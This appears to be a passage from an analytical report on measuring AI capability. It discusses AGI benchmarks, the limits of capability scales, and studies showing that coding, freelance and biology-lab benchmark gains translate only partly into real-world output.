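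The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models because the standard harness is the same for every company, but a customer who gets OpenAI's memory features along with the model may care more about the 99.9%. Krakauer defends testing models with tools, arguing that testing them without tools is like forbidding a literate person to write anything down. But if a harness suits one kind of puzzle especially well, the score partly reflects the skill of the harness's designers and may not carry over to other tasks.

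The 37-point gap also shows that generality, as this test measures it, isn't a fixed property of the model. The comparison with people depends on who those people were, and Costa recommends stating this.

OpenAI describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, but the foundation doesn't claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI). The rapid rise in scores could mean that models have become much better at learning unfamiliar rules, or that developers trained them on similar games. Testing high-scoring models in unfamiliar settings that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3 would be one way to tell.

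Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a broader approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they divide this into ten abilities drawn from research on human intelligence:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
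- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed.

Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for storing long-term memories.

The ten separate results are more useful than the total. A model with full marks on everything except storing memories would score 90%, yet it could not learn a new job from one week to the next. A model that could do everything except hear would also score 90%, though many employers would hardly notice that it couldn't hear.

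The ten abilities also come from studies of how people differ from one another. Models may differ in other ways, and the list omits abilities that no person has, such as predicting the effects of mutations from raw DNA. The ADeLe Team also objects that the definition doesn't place tasks and models on common scales and so can't predict well which tasks a model can do.

### Do equal gains in a score mean equal gains in ability?

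Even if everyone agreed on which abilities to include, a general intelligence score would put models in a rough order without showing how much better one is than another. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that every measure of AI capability has this weakness.

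In Epoch AI's index, the size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve that the method assumes. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise in score from 50% to 88% counts as 2.0 units of capability, and a rise from 88% to 98% counts as 1.9. If the method assumed a straight line, the second gain would be about a quarter of the first. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted their data about as well as the S-shaped curve.

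Time horizons show the same problem more clearly. METR estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined, which Lewis finds absurd. Taking the logarithm of the horizon gives much more even steps, but nothing in the data shows that the logarithm is the right choice.

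Lewis also questions whether progress really sped up in 2024, as both the index and METR's test suggest. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared at about the time developers were moving to reasoning models. He estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The longer tasks in METR's test also seem to separate models more sharply than the shortest ones. Steady progress could then look like acceleration in both measures, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. Lewis says his case about the index is far from conclusive, since real acceleration would fit the same data.

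One reader replied that temperature once had the same problem. Thermometers that work in different ways can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between, yet people eventually settled on a useful scale. The reader also argued that engineers use imperfect measures by building a model that links something they can measure to a result they need, then checking it constantly. Lewis discusses temperature too, but points out that physicists had a theory of heat to guide them and fixed points such as freezing to check against, while AI researchers have no equivalent of either.

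Another reader replied that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with the critic. If so, the criticism applies mainly to people who treat a graph of the index as a direct measure of AI progress.

The argument also affects claims about the speed of progress much more than some other uses of a score. Epoch AI's estimate that progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability before and after 2024. A forecast that some model will score at least 166 by January 2027 doesn't need this assumption, because anyone can check it without knowing how much capability a point represents. Lewis accepts that replacing one reasonable curve with another would leave the broad upward trend in place, and a buyer who wants the better of two models only needs to know which ranks higher.

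## Why do test scores and effects on society diverge?

Test scores and effects on society diverge because a test usually covers only one part of a job, under simplified conditions. The rest of the job limits the total gain. In one large study, developers who adopted AI coding tools recorded up to 180% more changes to code but released only about 30% more software. Better models close some of the gap. The best AI system completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard in October 2025, and 41.3% in November 2026.

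### From a capable model to an effect

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to settle claims for storm damage. In tests, the model reads claim forms and photographs as well as experienced staff do. But settling a claim takes 20 steps, including finding the policy, estimating the repair and writing to the customer, and one mistake can spoil the result. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ.

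| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, it settles only 36% of claims correctly, the same as the success rate for the 20-step cyberattack described earlier. If staff or software catch and fix half of the errors, each step in effect succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the share of claims settled correctly rises to 60%.

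The model also needs knowledge that isn't in the claim file. In an essay written when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why nobody had fully automated email, since models could already write a reasonable message faster than any person. Answering an email about a job, though, requires knowing whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but much of the other context comes from conversations that nobody recorded, and recording them would create privacy problems.

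The insurer then has to connect the model to its payment system, decide how much money the model may send without approval, pay for the computing and train its staff. Any of these steps can delay or end the project.

If the model works, the slowest remaining part of the job limits the gain, as telephone calls did for the clinic administrator. When a model does a share s of the work k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

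1 / (1 − s + s/k).

| Share of the job the model speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Beyond a certain speed, extending the model to more of the job adds far more than making it faster.

Customers will respond too. If claims take a day instead of a month, people may claim for small damage they used to ignore, and a few will use AI to fake photographs. The insurer's costs could rise even if the model works as intended. Each of these steps adds uncertainty, which is partly why forecasters have done worse on revenue and risk ratings than on most benchmarks.

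### Software: more code, fewer extra releases

The best evidence comes from software, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools keep detailed records. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

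The trial tested a small group of experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had taken part in the earlier trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

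METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

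Company records avoid this problem but have others. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. By April 2026, merged pull requests per active developer had slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

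AI probably caused only part of that rise. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though those methods may attribute gains from AI to changes over time. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, with no limit on how much AI its developers could use.

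The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra pull requests didn't come just from cutting the same work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by automating review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
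| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |

The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. That measure would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain. Automated review may not relieve reviewers elsewhere either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, nearly all of whom had experience with AI review, and found no support for the idea that it removes the difficulty of handling so many changes.

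A pull request is still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

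| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair, because only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. Those agents can't release software, so the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without those agents, commits rose about 140%, still far more than releases.

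Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly extra code substitutes for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. If code x and human effort h have equal weight at some stage, this elasticity gives

output = (0.5 × x⁻³ + 0.5 × h⁻³)^(−1/3).

Starting from x = h = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26% unless people also put in more effort or a model takes over some of their work.

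How much people use new software also limits its effect on society. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and less sharply in Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

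Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but this figure needs similar caution. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. If each line of code is as useful as before, coding agents more than doubled that output in every model. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and only Claude, an Anthropic model, had checked the mathematics.

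### Paid work: tasks and whole projects

Two benchmarks of paid work published in October 2025 seemed to give opposite results. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They concluded that the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of the experts. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably.

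The benchmarks differ in how much of a job they cover. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. The projects in their own benchmark are complete commissions, including animated advertisements, architectural plans and product designs, and took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. One misplaced wall can make an otherwise excellent floor plan fail.

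Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen fast.

| Date | Best system | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, an AI agent | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November result comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). On 10 November, the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was at 21.3%, so the record depends heavily on one model.

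Some of the rise up to July came from giving the newer models over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a separate AI critic that sent poor work back for revision. The trend is therefore a less reliable measure of the models themselves, though it better reflects what a customer with similar resources could get.

Cost can also limit use. In the index, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 at its 15.8% success rate ($150/0.158), compared with a median freelance price of $200 and an average of $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would be about $360. Actual spending was probably lower because most attempts were unlikely to reach the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable results.

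Software can't yet do that checking well. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built and tuned on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

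A forecaster also can't use time horizons to predict the index, because up to July, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They could not do some jobs that people do quickly, such as writing down music by ear, but they finished in minutes some illustrations that take people hours.

The projects exclude physical work and anything that requires talking to the client, so 41% of them does not equal 41% of remote work. Results from tests inside a real organisation are less impressive. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models, including these two newer models. None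 met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Work that meets two-thirds of the criteria may save a colleague time, or fixing it may take as long as redoing it.

Freelancers' experience is mixed so far. In a survey for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45% of digital freelancers had more work than a year earlier and 15% had less. Clients had asked 36.6% of them to fix or finish work produced by AI, and 28.7% to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. According to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects, though both companies benefit from that message. Surveys of current freelancers also miss people who have stopped freelancing.

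### Biology: written tests and the laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of how to plan and fix experiments. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has become a common measure of whether AI could help someone misuse biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' knowledge helps beginners in practice, using a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience.

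The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025, working on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

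The models may still have helped, since people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

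With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. A conventional trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

The records also suggest why models with high test scores helped beginners so little. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and beginners couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. A written test of a model doesn't measure the user's manual skill or ability to spot a wrong answer.

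The models in the trial are now more than a year old. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, describes Anthropic's more recent tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 with teams of experts. In one exercise with a 16-hour limit, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model had poor judgement about which ideas were new and which details mattered. The teams also produced plans rather than running experiments, and METR's first trial showed that people can be very wrong about how much time AI saves them.

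### Slow by nature, or only late?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and spreading those products through the economy. People and organisations change slowly, and they have good reason to be careful where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a better model speeds up only part of the process.

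The opposing view is that effects on society will catch up with test scores as models improve. On this view, today's models are too unreliable to do whole jobs, so people have to check and finish their work. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index supports this, as does METR's belief that AI now speeds up developers whom it used to slow down.

The GitHub data give some support to both views. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the developer added roughly another 70% to commits and 20% to releases. The newer tools therefore raised releases more, as the lag view predicts. But for both kinds of tool, releases rose only a little over a quarter as much as commits, so the later stages held back about the same share of the gain.

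The main question is whether models can take over the slowest step. At the company with the doubling target, people didn't have enough time to review code, and AI took over much of the reviewing within months. If that review is good enough, the obstacle was temporary. But better coding doesn't give app users more hours in the day, make cells grow faster, or help patients in a drug trial recover sooner. The slow view seems right where such limits dominate, even for much more capable models. A forecaster who assumes decades of delay could be badly wrong, though, if the obstacle is mainly poor or unreliable work.

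### Better evidence than scores

Uplift trials measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Unlike benchmarks, they capture the user's mistakes as well as the model's. But they are slow. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared the following February, newer models were available. Researchers should also measure the effect again later, since AI's effect on political opinions had mostly faded within months.

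A company could run a field experiment in an ordinary workplace by giving a new tool to randomly chosen teams first and comparing finished products or customer complaints six months later. Because every team gets the tool eventually, fewer people would refuse to take part than in METR's trial. But teams talk to one another, which can make the comparison less reliable.

Usage records show what people do with a model on a large scale. According to METR, Claude Code wrote about 4% of all commits on GitHub in early 2026. But it is hard to tell from such records whether using a model makes developers more productive, because developers who were already productive may use it the most.

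Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, but they miss harms that go unnoticed or unreported. Interpreting them also requires data on how much the models are used. If reported incidents double while use grows fourfold, the rate per use halves, even though total harm grows.

An explicit risk model combines these kinds of evidence. Suppose 200 criminal groups a year try to extort money from hospitals by breaking into their computers. Half find a way in, 20% of those avoid detection long enough to do damage, and 30% of those get paid. That makes 200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 successful attacks a year.

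| Change | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| AI raises the chance of finding a way in to 90% | 11 |
| AI raises the chance of avoiding detection to 90% | 27 |
| AI makes attacks so easy that 1,000 groups try | 30 |
| 1,000 groups try, but hospitals' own AI halves the chance of avoiding detection | 15 |

A benchmark of finding security flaws would cover only the change with the smallest effect. The largest number of attacks comes from more people trying, even though their chance of success doesn't improve. Trials can supply the probabilities in this kind of risk model, and usage records can help estimate the number of attempts. The result can then be checked against incident reports. If hospitals report 40 successful attacks in a year and the risk model's estimate is 15, at least one number in the model is wrong.
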